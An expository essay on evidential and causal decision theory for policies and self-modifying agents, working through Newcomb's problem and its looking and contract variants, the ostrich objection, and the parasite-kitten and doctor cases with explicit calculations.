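# Evidential decision theory for policies, and Bayesian agents that modify themselves

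## Evidential decision theory, policies and agents that can change themselves

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an agent's options by how good the agent should expect the world to be given that it takes each one. The rational choice is the top-ranked option. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), ranks options only by what they would cause. The two theories agree about most choices, but they disagree when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it does not cause. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the late 1960s.

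Most of that argument concerns a single choice. Real agents make many choices and learn new things between them, so a careful agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that specifies an action for everything it might observe. EDT can rank policies as well as acts, but there is more than one way to do this, and the different ways lead to different behaviour. Some agents may also be able to rewrite their own decision rule, as a program with access to its source code could. Such an agent has to decide whether to keep using EDT, and EDT does not necessarily recommend doing so.

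### Expected utility, evidence and causes

The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, where an outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. Choosing which probabilities to use is less simple. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she has more fun if she does not study, and that she should therefore not study. She has overlooked that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing has a utility of 1 if she studies and 5 if she does not, and failing has a utility of −8 if she studies and −2 if she does not. Then she should study, because studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) =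 0.1, while not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

The 0.9 and the 0.2 are conditional probabilities. The probability of S given A is P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A): of all the probability the student gives to studying, nine tenths goes to cases in which she passes. EDT uses these as its weights throughout. For an option a, with o running over the possible outcomes and u(o) the utility of each,

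EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) · u(o).

Jeffrey's own version is more general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, he took propositions, statements that can be true or false, as the objects of both belief and desire. The desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the different ways p could be true, each weighted by its probability given p. An act is a proposition the agent can make true, so agents need probabilities for their own acts. The philosopher Isaac Levi denies that anyone can have these probabilities while still deliberating, but James Joyce, a defender of CDT, thinks it is possible. "I follow this policy" is also a proposition, so the formula seems to cover policies without alteration.

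The trouble with conditional probabilities, for a causal theorist, is that they pick up evidence of every kind. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads, yet the first toss has no influence on the second. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set the two theories side by side in a small model. It contains a hidden state s, a fact unknown to the agent which may influence both what the agent does and what happens to it. EDT forecasts the outcome by

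P(o | a) = Σ_s P(o | s, a) · P(s | a).

CDT puts an intervention in place of the conditioning. Judea Pearl's do-operator, written do(a), cuts every influence that runs into the action, sets the action by hand and leaves the rest of the model as it was:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ_s P(o | s, a) · P(s).

CDT then averages utilities with these weights, as EDT does with its own. The formulas differ only in that EDT uses P(s | a), since an evidential agent treats its action as evidence about the hidden state, while CDT uses the agent's prior belief, P(s).

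### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, Robert Nozick published the case that made this difference famous, and named it Newcomb's problem after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, while the other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 or nothing at all. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

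| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let e be the predictor's error rate, the same whichever way the agent chooses, and let the agent start out thinking it equally likely that the opaque box is full or empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the box is full given that the agent takes one box is ½(1 − e) / [½(1 − e) + ½e], which is 1 − e. Given that it takes both, the probability is e. With utility equal to dollars, EDT values the options at

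one box: (1 − e) × 1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − e) × 1,000 + e × 1,001,000 = 1,000 + 1,000,000e.

Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when 999,000 exceeds 2,000,000e, that is, when the error rate e is below 0.4995, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin flip. At an error rate of 1%, the expected payoff is 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both.

Under CDT, the probability of a full box stays at one half whichever option the agent chooses, so the expected payoff is $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for two. With a different starting probability q, the expected payoffs are $1,000,000q and $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both boxes is always worth $1,000 more. The predictor's error rate doesn't enter the calculation, so a causal agent takes both boxes however good the predictor is.

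The threshold of 0.4995 depends on equal error rates for the two choices. MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox* gives the general condition that the probability of a full box given one-boxing must exceed its probability given two-boxing by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. A predictor can be highly accurate overall without meeting this condition. If 99% of people take one box, a predictor that always predicts one-boxing is right 99% of the time, but the box is full for everybody, so an evidential agent who knows this takes both boxes.

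Each side has an argument that its supporters find close to decisive. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the opaque box. The friend would advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent knows the advice without hearing it. Two-boxers compare the one-boxers' money to the wealth of people who fly business class, which their choice of seat did not produce. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers favored taking both boxes and 31.2% favored taking one.

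Some defenders of EDT deny that it leads to one-boxing. They argue that the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent who already knows these learns nothing more about the box from its choice. P(s | a) then equals P(s), and EDT agrees with CDT. This "tickle defence" requires an agent with good self-knowledge, and it fails when the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

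According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists may grant that a rational person would prepare for Newcomb's problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, while maintaining that taking one box is itself irrational. Choosing an act and choosing what sort of agent to be are then separate questions, which may have different answers.

### Histories, policies and self-modification

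An agent that acts more than once alternates between actions and observations. Suppose an office worker can work, look at cat pictures or open the window, and after each action she observes whether she has a headache. This example extends a remark by Everitt and colleagues that looking at cat pictures online may be evidence of bad air in the room. A history is the record of her actions and observations so far, such as "looked at cat pictures, got a headache". A policy assigns an action to every possible history, such as "open the window after any headache, otherwise work". The hidden state is whether the air is stale, which affects both her concentration and whether she gets a headache.

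Her prior is what she believes before the observations, and her posterior is what she believes after taking them into account. Suppose her prior probability that the air is stale is 0.1, and she gets a headache with probability 0.6 in stale air and 0.1 in fresh air. After a headache, her posterior probability that the air is stale is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4. If she is an evidential agent, noticing that she is looking at the cat pictures will change this probability again.

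A plan is time consistent if the agent still wants to follow it when each later step arrives. Everitt and colleagues require the action that the policy prescribes to be the best one at every history, including histories that the policy would never lead to. Plans can be inconsistent for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. Suppose someone has a bottle of wine that improves daily, and at any moment she cares only about today and tomorrow. On Monday she plans to drink it on Tuesday. On Tuesday she also cares about Wednesday, so she puts it off again, and she never drinks it. An agent with a fixed last day, who cares equally about every day until then, doesn't have this problem, so Everitt and colleagues give their agents a fixed lifetime to rule out this source of inconsistency.

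A self-modifying agent changes the rule it will use later. Suppose an agent using CDT learns on Monday that a predictor will examine it on Tuesday, fill the boxes accordingly and offer them on Wednesday. Rewriting itself on Monday to take one box would cause the predictor to put the million in its box, so CDT favours the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue more generally in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that an agent about to enter a situation where CDT does badly has a causal reason to stop using CDT. They hold that EDT is unstable too, for similar reasons.

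One objection to treating a policy as an option is that, on a common view described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle of maximising utility applies only to what an agent can do at will, immediately. An agent can't carry out a whole sequence of choices at will. It makes each choice when the time comes, and the sequence is rational if the choices in it are. The objection has force when a person merely intends to follow a plan, but much less when an agent can rewrite itself, because such an agent can install a policy immediately, in a single act.

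### Three choices in applying EDT to policies

Replacing the act in the formula with a policy p gives EU(p) = Σ_o P(o | p) · u(o). The term P(o | p) requires three choices, and a policy-level EDT has no definite meaning without them.

One question is how much of the agent's own behaviour to use as evidence. When the office worker forecasts whether she will get a headache, she can condition on her next action only, or on everything her policy prescribes for the rest of the day. Everitt and colleagues describe this as the difference between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am", and they build a sequential theory on each, action-evidential (SAEDT) and policy-evidential (SPEDT). The two coincide when only one step is left. The argument for using the whole policy is that the agent already has its plan in mind, so ignoring the plan discards information. The argument against is that the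 forecast of the next observation then depends on what the agent would do in later situations, most of which will never arise. CDT has a single sequential version (SCDT) because it treats actions as interventions, which give no evidence about the hidden state, so including future actions changes nothing.

The agent must also evaluate its policy using either its current beliefs or its prior. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difference with blackmail. A researcher who predicts the agent well can release a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and the researcher will release it only when confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying is better according to the agent's current beliefs, because it costs less. According to the prior, a policy of refusing is better, because an agent with that policy will hardly ever face the virus.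 Updateless decision theory (UDT) uses the prior. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a UDT agent can always choose the policy of acting on its latest information where that is best, whereas an agent that always acts on its latest information cannot imitate a UDT agent. But a UDT agent that does face the virus must refuse to pay, knowing that it will lose at least $50 million more than if it paid. The choice between current beliefs and the prior is independent of the choice between evaluating actions and evaluating policies. For example, a policy-evidential agent conditions on its whole future policy and on everything it has seen so far.

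We still need to specify which fact in the model "the agent follows policy p" refers to. Everitt and colleagues take it to be a fact about behaviour, that the agent's actual actions match what p prescribes. It could instead be a fact about the agent's program, that it would respond to each observation as p prescribes, or the event of the agent installing p. These readings can give different probabilities. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then answers yes or no, and its model of itself gives yes a probability of 0.9 after heads and 0.5 after tails. Consider the policy of always answering yes. On the behavioural reading, the cases that match the policy have probability 0.45 with heads and 0.25 with tails, so the probability of heads given the policy is 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. If the policy is instead a fact about the program, settled before the toss and independent of it, the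 probability of heads stays at 0.5. On the behavioural reading, the same events can also match several policies. For example, heads followed by yes fits both "always yes" and "yes only after heads".

Soares and Fallenstein favour something close to the program reading. They argue that an agent should imagine varying the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a predictor. They concede that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of this.

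On any of these readings, the agent has to give the policy a probability above zero, since otherwise P(o | p) is undefined. An agent certain of what it will do therefore cannot evaluate any alternative. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action some probability. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that this is enough. They describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its hardware. The conditional probability is then defined but misleading. Given that it takes the best action, the agent must conclude that it has been damaged, and it would pay a lot to have itself reset.

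## Newcomb's problem with a chance to look and with a contract

Everitt and colleagues answer all three of these questions. Their two evidential theories differ in how much of the agent's own behaviour counts as evidence. Every agent in their model forecasts from its current beliefs, and "the agent follows policy p" is a fact about behaviour, so a policy has a definite value under each theory. Two small extensions of Newcomb's problem show how these values differ. In one, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing, and in the other it may sign a contract that penalises two-boxing.

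### The model and the three value functions

At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o, which carries a utility u(o). The agent's model P assigns a probability to each hidden state s, and then to each action and observation in turn, given the hidden state and everything that has happened so far. For a life of two steps,

P(s, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) = P(s) · P(a₁ | s) · P(o₁ | s, a₁) · P(a₂ | s, a₁, o₁) · P(o₂ | s, a₁, o₁, a₂).

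The factors for a₁ and a₂ are the agent's beliefs about its own behaviour. In Newcomb's problem they reflect the predictor's accuracy, because the model assigns one-boxing a high probability when the box is full and a low probability when it is empty.

Let V_p(h, a) be the total utility the agent expects from now until the end of its life if it takes action a after history h and follows policy p from then on. The three theories compute it as follows:

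SAEDT: V_p(h, a) = Σ_o P(o | h, a) · [u(o) + V_p(h, a, o)]

SPEDT: V_p(h, a) = Σ_o P(o | h, a, p⁺) · [u(o) + V_p(h, a, o)]

SCDT: V_p(h, a) = Σ_o P(o | h, do(a)) · [u(o) + V_p(h, a, o)]

Here p⁺ is the event that all the agent's later actions match what p prescribes. The term V_p(h, a, o) is the value of continuing from the longer history, given by the same formula one step later for the action p prescribes there. The value is zero after the last step, so one can work backwards from the end. The theories differ only in how the agent forecasts the next observation. Each theory requires the agent to adopt a time-consistent policy, one whose prescribed action has the highest V_p(h, a) at every history h.

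A causal agent in this model still learns from what it has already done. Its forecast is

P(o | h, do(a)) = Σ_s P(s | h) · P(o | s, h, a),

and the history h includes its past actions. Only the action it is now considering tells it nothing about the hidden state.

One could try to build a policy-level version of SCDT by intervening on all the agent's future actions at once, but Everitt and colleagues prove that this changes nothing. Two steps are enough to see why. An intervention deletes the factors for a₁ and a₂ from the model, which leaves

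P(o₁, o₂ | do(p)) = Σ_s P(s) · P(o₁ | s, a₁) · P(o₂ | s, a₁, o₁, a₂),

with a₁ and a₂ set to whatever p prescribes. To forecast o₁ alone, add up over all values of o₂. The last factor then sums to one and drops out, and what remains is the forecast for do(a₁). Conditioning on the policy, by contrast, keeps the factor P(a₂ | s, a₁, o₁). That factor can vary with s and o₁, so it gives more weight to the hidden states and first observations that make the planned second action likely. SAEDT leaves this reweighting out of its forecast of o₁, and SPEDT includes it.

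A weakness of SCDT is that its verdicts depend on how the modeller represents uncertainty. A modeller can merge the hidden states of any model into one by treating the uncertainty they represented as chance in the environment. The probabilities of everything the agent can see or do stay the same, so SAEDT and SPEDT give the same values as before. But SCDT now agrees with SAEDT, because there is no longer any uncertainty about the hidden state for them to treat differently. A causal agent would therefore one-box in a model of Newcomb's problem that did not represent the box's contents as a hidden state. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question how to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

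### Looking into the box

In the looking variant, the agent first decides whether to look into the opaque box and then takes one box or both. Looking is free. The predictor's error rate is 0.01 and the box is full with probability 0.5. In the model, the agent is equally likely to look whether the box is full or empty, and it one-boxes with probability 0.99 when the box is full and 0.01 when it is empty, even if it has looked.

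An agent that looks can respond to what it sees in four ways, and an agent that doesn't look has two options, which makes six policies. Everitt and colleagues give their values in dollars, and the code that Leike and Everitt published alongside the paper reproduces them:

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box whatever is there | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
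| Look, then take both boxes whatever is there | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, then take one box only if it is full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, then take one box only if it is empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both boxes | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

If the agent doesn't look, this is the ordinary Newcomb's problem with the usual values. Action-evidential and policy-evidential agents differ in how they value looking and then one-boxing. An action-evidential agent predicts what it will see by conditioning only on the fact that it looks. Looking is equally likely whether the box is full or empty, so the agent expects a full box with probability 0.5. One-boxing afterwards can't raise this probability, because by then the agent has seen the contents. A policy-evidential agent also conditions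 on its plan to take one box. In the model, the probability that the box is full and the agent looks and one-boxes is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.2475. The probability of the same behaviour with an empty box is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025. Given the policy, the box is therefore full with probability 0.2475 / 0.25 = 0.99.

Looking and then one-boxing ties for best by SPEDT's figures, but SPEDT rules it out because the policy is not time consistent. Once the agent has seen a full box, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the values are $0 and $1,000. The agent would therefore take both boxes in either case.

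### What the time-consistency clause does

We can find the policy that an evidential agent actually adopts by working backwards. If it has looked, it takes both boxes. If it hasn't, it takes one, because the expected payoff is 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both. At the start, it therefore chooses between not looking and then taking one box, or looking and then taking both. Not looking is better under both theories, by 990,000 to 501,000 under SAEDT and by 990,000 to 11,000 under SPEDT. The causal agent takes both boxes in every case and is indifferent to looking.

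SPEDT is less of a policy-level theory than its name suggests. The agent uses its future policy as evidence when it forecasts, but it chooses only one action at a time and takes its later actions to be whatever it will then prefer. At the last step, the agent has no future policy to condition on, and once it has seen the box, it has no hidden state left to learn about, so all three theories give the same answer.

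Without the clause, a policy-evidential agent could make unwelcome events improbable by planning to respond to them strangely. Suppose that rain has a probability of 0.5, and that the agent assigns probability 0.01 to dancing outside if it rains and 0.99 to going for a walk if it stays dry. Given the policy "dance if it rains, walk if it doesn't", the probability of rain is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.495) = 0.01, so an agent that hates rain would rate this policy highly. Everitt and colleagues raise the same worry about rain and answer that most such policies fail the time-consistency test, because the agent doesn't want to dance when it does rain.

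Looking and then one-boxing gets its 990,000 by the same arithmetic. The model assigns a probability of only 0.01 to one-boxing in front of an empty box, so planning to do it makes the empty box improbable. In Newcomb's problem the correlation comes from a predictor who responds to what sort of agent it faces, while the rain involves no such predictor, so many people will feel that the cases differ. But SPEDT's formula contains only the probabilities, which can be identical in both cases, so a clause that excludes the absurd plan about the rain also excludes the attractive plan about the box.

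Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get. By that standard, an agent in the looking variant should one-box and be indifferent about looking, but none of their three theories produces this behaviour. An agent that behaved this way would sometimes have to turn down $1,000 after seeing that the other box is empty. The same requirement arises when the boxes are transparent from the start.

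### The contract

In the contract variant, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract before the predictor makes its prediction. An agent that signs must pay another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the model, signing also sets the prediction to one-boxing, so an agent that signs is certain to find the million.

| Policy | SAEDT | SPEDT | SCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
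| Sign, take both boxes | 699,000 | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both boxes | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The penalty for taking both boxes is twice the amount in the transparent box, so after signing the contract every agent prefers one box, by $1,000. The evidential agents refuse the contract because they would take one box anyway, and they value refusing at $990,000 and signing at $700,000. The causal agent knows it will take both boxes if it refuses, which it values at only $501,000, so it signs and pays $300,000 to make itself take one box.

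If the predictor had already filled the box, signing the contract could not cause the million to be there, so a causal agent would see the contract as a pure loss. Signing before the prediction resembles the Monday rewrite, except that the agent keeps its decision rule and changes the payoffs so that the rule leads to one-boxing.

The evidential agents would also sign if the fee were below $10,000, because the contract guarantees the million and so removes the 1% risk of a wrong prediction. The causal agent would pay up to $499,000, the difference between $1,000,000 and $501,000, but this figure depends on its starting belief that the box is as likely to be full as empty. A causal agent that understood itself would expect the predictor to foresee its two-boxing. If it put the probability of a full box at 0.01, it would value refusing at only $11,000 and would pay up to $989,000 for the contract.

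### The price of not looking

Now suppose that somebody will open the opaque box in front of the agent unless it pays to keep the box shut, and that paying is no evidence about the contents. The causal agent expects $501,000 either way and pays nothing. The most an evidential agent would pay is the difference between what it expects without a look and what it expects after one:

SAEDT: 990,000 − 501,000 = 489,000

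SPEDT: 990,000 − 11,000 = 979,000

If the predictor's error rate is e, these prices are 499,000 − 1,000,000e and 999,000 − 2,000,000e. Both fall as the predictor gets worse, and reach zero when it is barely better than a coin flip.

The two prices differ because the agents expect to see different things. The action-evidential agent gives a full box an even chance, while the policy-evidential agent expects an empty one because it knows it would two-box after looking. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells analyses the same variant, which he calls "Viewcomb", and reasons as the policy-evidential agent does. His agent is certain that it will two-box if it looks, so the probability of a full box is the same given looking as given two-boxing. For a predictor that is 60% reliable, he calculates an expected $401,000 for looking and $600,000 for one-boxing without looking.

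Wells's assumption seems better for an agent with any self-knowledge. SAEDT's 501,000 depends on a model in which looking is unrelated to what is in the box and an agent that has seen a full box has a 99% chance of leaving the $1,000 behind, though neither evidential agent would leave it. If the agent's model of itself included that it two-boxes whenever it looks, looking would be evidence of an empty box, and an action-evidential agent would also get 11,000.

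### Does EDT manage the news?

On either figure, the agent would give up a lot of money to avoid learning something already settled that it could learn for free. David Lewis complained in 1981 that followers of EDT irrationally manage the news they receive, and he compared them to ostriches. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow spells out the complaint: evidential agents favour acts that bring good news about the world, even when those acts make the world worse than the alternatives would. Paying to keep a box shut looks like a clear example of this.

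It also conflicts with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that an agent never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before it chooses. *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow 2017) sets out the proof. An agent that looks can pick the best act for each finding, while an agent that doesn't look must pick one act for all of them, and a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sums. The proof assumes that each finding has the same probability whichever act the agent picks. This is false for an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem, since a full box has probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. Two-boxing is $1,000 better after either finding, but one-boxing still has the higher expected value overall because a full box is so much more likely given one-boxing.

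Violating Good's theorem is not a serious fault in itself. Wells, a critic of EDT, points out that CDT sometimes violates it too, as Patrick Maher showed in 1990. Ahmed and Salow give a counterexample that involves no predictor. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in sixty directions, and an agent who glances at it can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand points at 53, the agent learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even. Wherever the hand points, the agent who glances comes to favour the wrong answer. If it can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on "even", or the same for "odd", it will buy the losing bet every time it looks first, so it does better not to look.

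Ahmed and Salow replace Good's principle with a weaker one, that a rational agent will make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent doesn't have to learn the answer to do this. They don't discuss Newcomb's problem, but the principle is useful there. A machine could inspect the opaque box and then take one box or both, according to instructions the agent has given it. The possible instructions correspond to the four looking policies, and "one box whatever is there" is worth 990,000 to a policy-evidential agent, exactly what it expects without the machine. Such an agent doesn't object to letting its act depend on the contents of the box, only to choosing after it has learned them.

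Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept a version of this defence, although they think Lewis was right about EDT. In their "Optional Newcomb", the experimenters will reveal the contents of the box unless the agent pays $1, and an evidential agent pays. They find this less damaging than it looks, because paying the dollar stops the agent's later self from making a choice that the agent now considers bad.

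The defence works for SPEDT but less well for SAEDT. If an agent fears only its own later choice, looking should do no harm once something guarantees that it will one-box afterwards. This holds for a SPEDT agent, which values one-boxing at $990,000 with or without a look. A SAEDT agent values looking and then one-boxing at $500,000, so it would pay up to $490,000 to keep the box shut even with its later choice fixed. By looking, it would lose the good news that one-boxing brings when the box is closed, which is close to what Lewis had in mind.

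Wells does not base his own objection on the looking variant either, because there an evidential agent refuses to look and so keeps to its original advice. He prefers a case in which EDT permits the look. One of two boxes, A and B, contains $100, and Sue may take one of them. A reliable predictor has arranged the boxes and two hidden switches, one red and one green. If it predicted that she would take A, four arrangements were equally likely:

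- money in A, both switches on
- money in A, only green on
- money in B, only green on
- money in B, both switches off

If it predicted B, the arrangements were the same with A and B swapped and red and green swapped. Sue may look at one switch before choosing. If she looks at the red switch and it is on, the money is certainly in A given that she takes A, and in B with probability 2/3 given that she takes B. If it is off, these probabilities are 1/3 for A and 0 for B. She will therefore take A whatever she sees, and by the same reasoning she will take B if she looks at the green switch. Her expected winnings are $50 whether she looks at either switch first or takes either box at once.

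Wells concludes that an evidential agent can manipulate what rationality requires of it by choosing which switch to look at. The time-consistency clause does not prevent this, because Sue will carry out the plan "look at the red switch, then take A". The result is odd, but the manipulation costs her nothing, since every option was worth $50 to begin with. Wells grants that he has no general proof that rational agents cannot do this, and that a defender of EDT could accept the manipulation.

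Isaacs and Levinstein's main case is more troubling. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. He goes through two rounds, and in each a light flashes red or green. Red has a 90% chance after tails and a 10% chance after heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red too, and the kidnappers then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he always makes the same decision on seeing red. If he sees red and doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he paid in the first, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate the probability for payers in a version where the lights also vary in brightness, which avoids some disputes about how to reason when one is unsure what time it is. It is about 0.867, so an evidential agent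 who cares enough about avoiding torture pays the dollar.

No later decision depends on this payment, so John can't say that he is protecting himself from a bad choice. Paying doesn't lower his risk either, since payers and non-payers get tortured equally often and the payers just see more red lights. Arif Ahmed, who has defended EDT at book length, answers the ostrich charge by defining an ostrich-like theory as one that tells people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes them think all is well. He points out that EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but hold that their case shows a flaw in EDT whatever one calls it. The verdict against John's payment seems right, but EDT recommends paying only if he judges the options after he has seen the light. Before any light has flashed, the probability of torture is one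 half whether he is a payer or not, provided that being a payer is no evidence about the coin. So an evidential agent that ranked policies by its prior would keep the dollar.

The last form of the objection is about money. One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is rational. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells makes the same argument against evidential agents, using a two-stage problem in which they pay to restrict their own later choice and end up poorer than causal agents. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that the two kinds of agent don't face the same decision problem. They start with different beliefs, because the evidential agent expects to follow EDT at the later stage and the causal agent expects to follow CDT. Ahmed finds four problems that Wells's example could be describing, and in each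 of them evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that EDT's defenders can afford this reply. In Newcomb's problem itself, the causal agent believes that the opaque box is empty and the evidential agent believes that it is full. If a difference in beliefs makes the comparison unfair, the one-boxers lose their favourite argument. He also offers a case that avoids the difficulty. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees it and announces "up" or "down". A demon that has predicted the agent's policy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs are:

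| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an evidential agent reasons that if it says "down", the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which pays 44. If it says "up", the demon will have foreseen that it says "up" after both heads and tails, and will guess at random, which pays 34 on average. So the agent says "down", and over many games it averages 42. An agent that always says "up", as one version of causal decision theory recommends, averages 127.

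Weatherson argues against the argument from riches and does not claim to have refuted EDT. If the 400 in the table were below 60, the evidential agents would end up richer, even though the decision after tails would be unchanged. The evidential way of weighing options doesn't cause their loss either, since an evidential agent that fixed its whole policy before the toss would compare 127 with 42 and always say "up". SPEDT's time-consistency clause excludes that policy because the agent prefers 44 to 34 once the coin has landed tails.

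## The parasite, the kitten and the doctor

Following EDT earns more money in Newcomb's problem, but its critics have often preferred cases about illness, where following the evidence looks more like superstition. The best known is the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, so EDT seems to advise against it, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer. The case is hard to judge on its own terms because we now know that smoking does cause cancer. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) therefore replaces the lesion with *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that lives mainly in cats. Infected rats are less afraid of cats, and some people speculate that infected humans are fonder of them.

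### Petting the kitten

In the version by Everitt and colleagues, somebody hands the agent a kitten, which it may pet or not. Petting is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. Half of all agents are infected, and petting doesn't cause infection. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2, so by Bayes' rule the probability of infection is 0.8 given petting and 0.2 given not petting. The two theories value the acts as follows:

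EDT, pet: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

EDT, don't pet: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

CDT, pet: 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4

CDT, don't pet: 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

An evidential agent leaves the kitten alone and a causal agent pets it. Altair's general condition is that an evidential agent pets the kitten only if the pleasure divided by the harm exceeds the difference between the two infection probabilities. Here the ratio is 0.1 and the difference is 0.6. A causal agent pets the kitten whenever petting is pleasant at all.

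Everitt and colleagues count petting as the winning move because it yields more utility. The agent is better off petting whether or not it is infected, but an agent in Newcomb's problem is also better off two-boxing whether or not the million is there, and they reject two-boxing. The cases differ because Newcomb's predictor responds to how the agent decides, so agents that follow EDT find the million. Infection doesn't depend on an agent's decision theory, so if half of all agents are infected, we should expect half of EDT's followers to be infected too. They would then average −5, and causal agents −4. The infection rate of 0.2 among non-petters may hold for people in general, but it doesn't hold for people who refrain because they follow EDT. An evidential agent that knew this would put its probability of infection at 0.5 whether or not it petted the kitten, so it would pet it.

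### Adding a doctor

In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any parasite. An agent that skips the doctor may then meet a kitten. Healthy agents always meet one, but infected agents do so with probability only 0.2, and otherwise they simply fall ill. In the model, infected and healthy agents are equally likely to see the doctor, so these are the possibilities for an agent that doesn't:

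| After skipping the doctor | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, no kitten | 0.40 | −10 |
| Infected, kitten, pets it | 0.08 | −9 |
| Infected, kitten, doesn't pet it | 0.02 | −10 |
| Healthy, kitten, pets it | 0.10 | 1 |
| Healthy, kitten, doesn't pet it | 0.40 | 0 |

We work backwards, starting with the decision about the kitten. If the agent doesn't pet the kitten, the probability of infection is 0.02 / 0.42 = 1/21, so not petting is worth −10/21, or about −0.48. If the agent pets it, the probability is 0.08 / 0.18 = 4/9, so petting is worth −31/9, or about −3.44. Both kinds of evidential agent therefore choose not to pet the kitten.

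They disagree about the doctor. An action-evidential agent (SAEDT) conditions its first forecast only on skipping the doctor, so it expects to meet no kitten with probability 0.4. It values skipping at

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7 ≈ −4.29.

This is worse than −4, so it sees the doctor.

A policy-evidential agent (SPEDT) also conditions on its plan, and the plan has to say what the agent does when no kitten appears. Nothing depends on this idle action, but the formal framework requires an action at every step, and Everitt and colleagues give the prescribed one a probability of 1/2. The no-kitten histories that match the plan then have probability 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.20, and the histories with an unpetted kitten have probability 0.42. Given the plan, the probability of no kitten is 0.20 / 0.62 = 10/31. (The paper's appendix prints 20/31 at this point, but goes on to use the correct figure.)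 Skipping the doctor is worth

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31 ≈ −3.55,

which is better than −4, so a policy-evidential agent stays away from the doctor.

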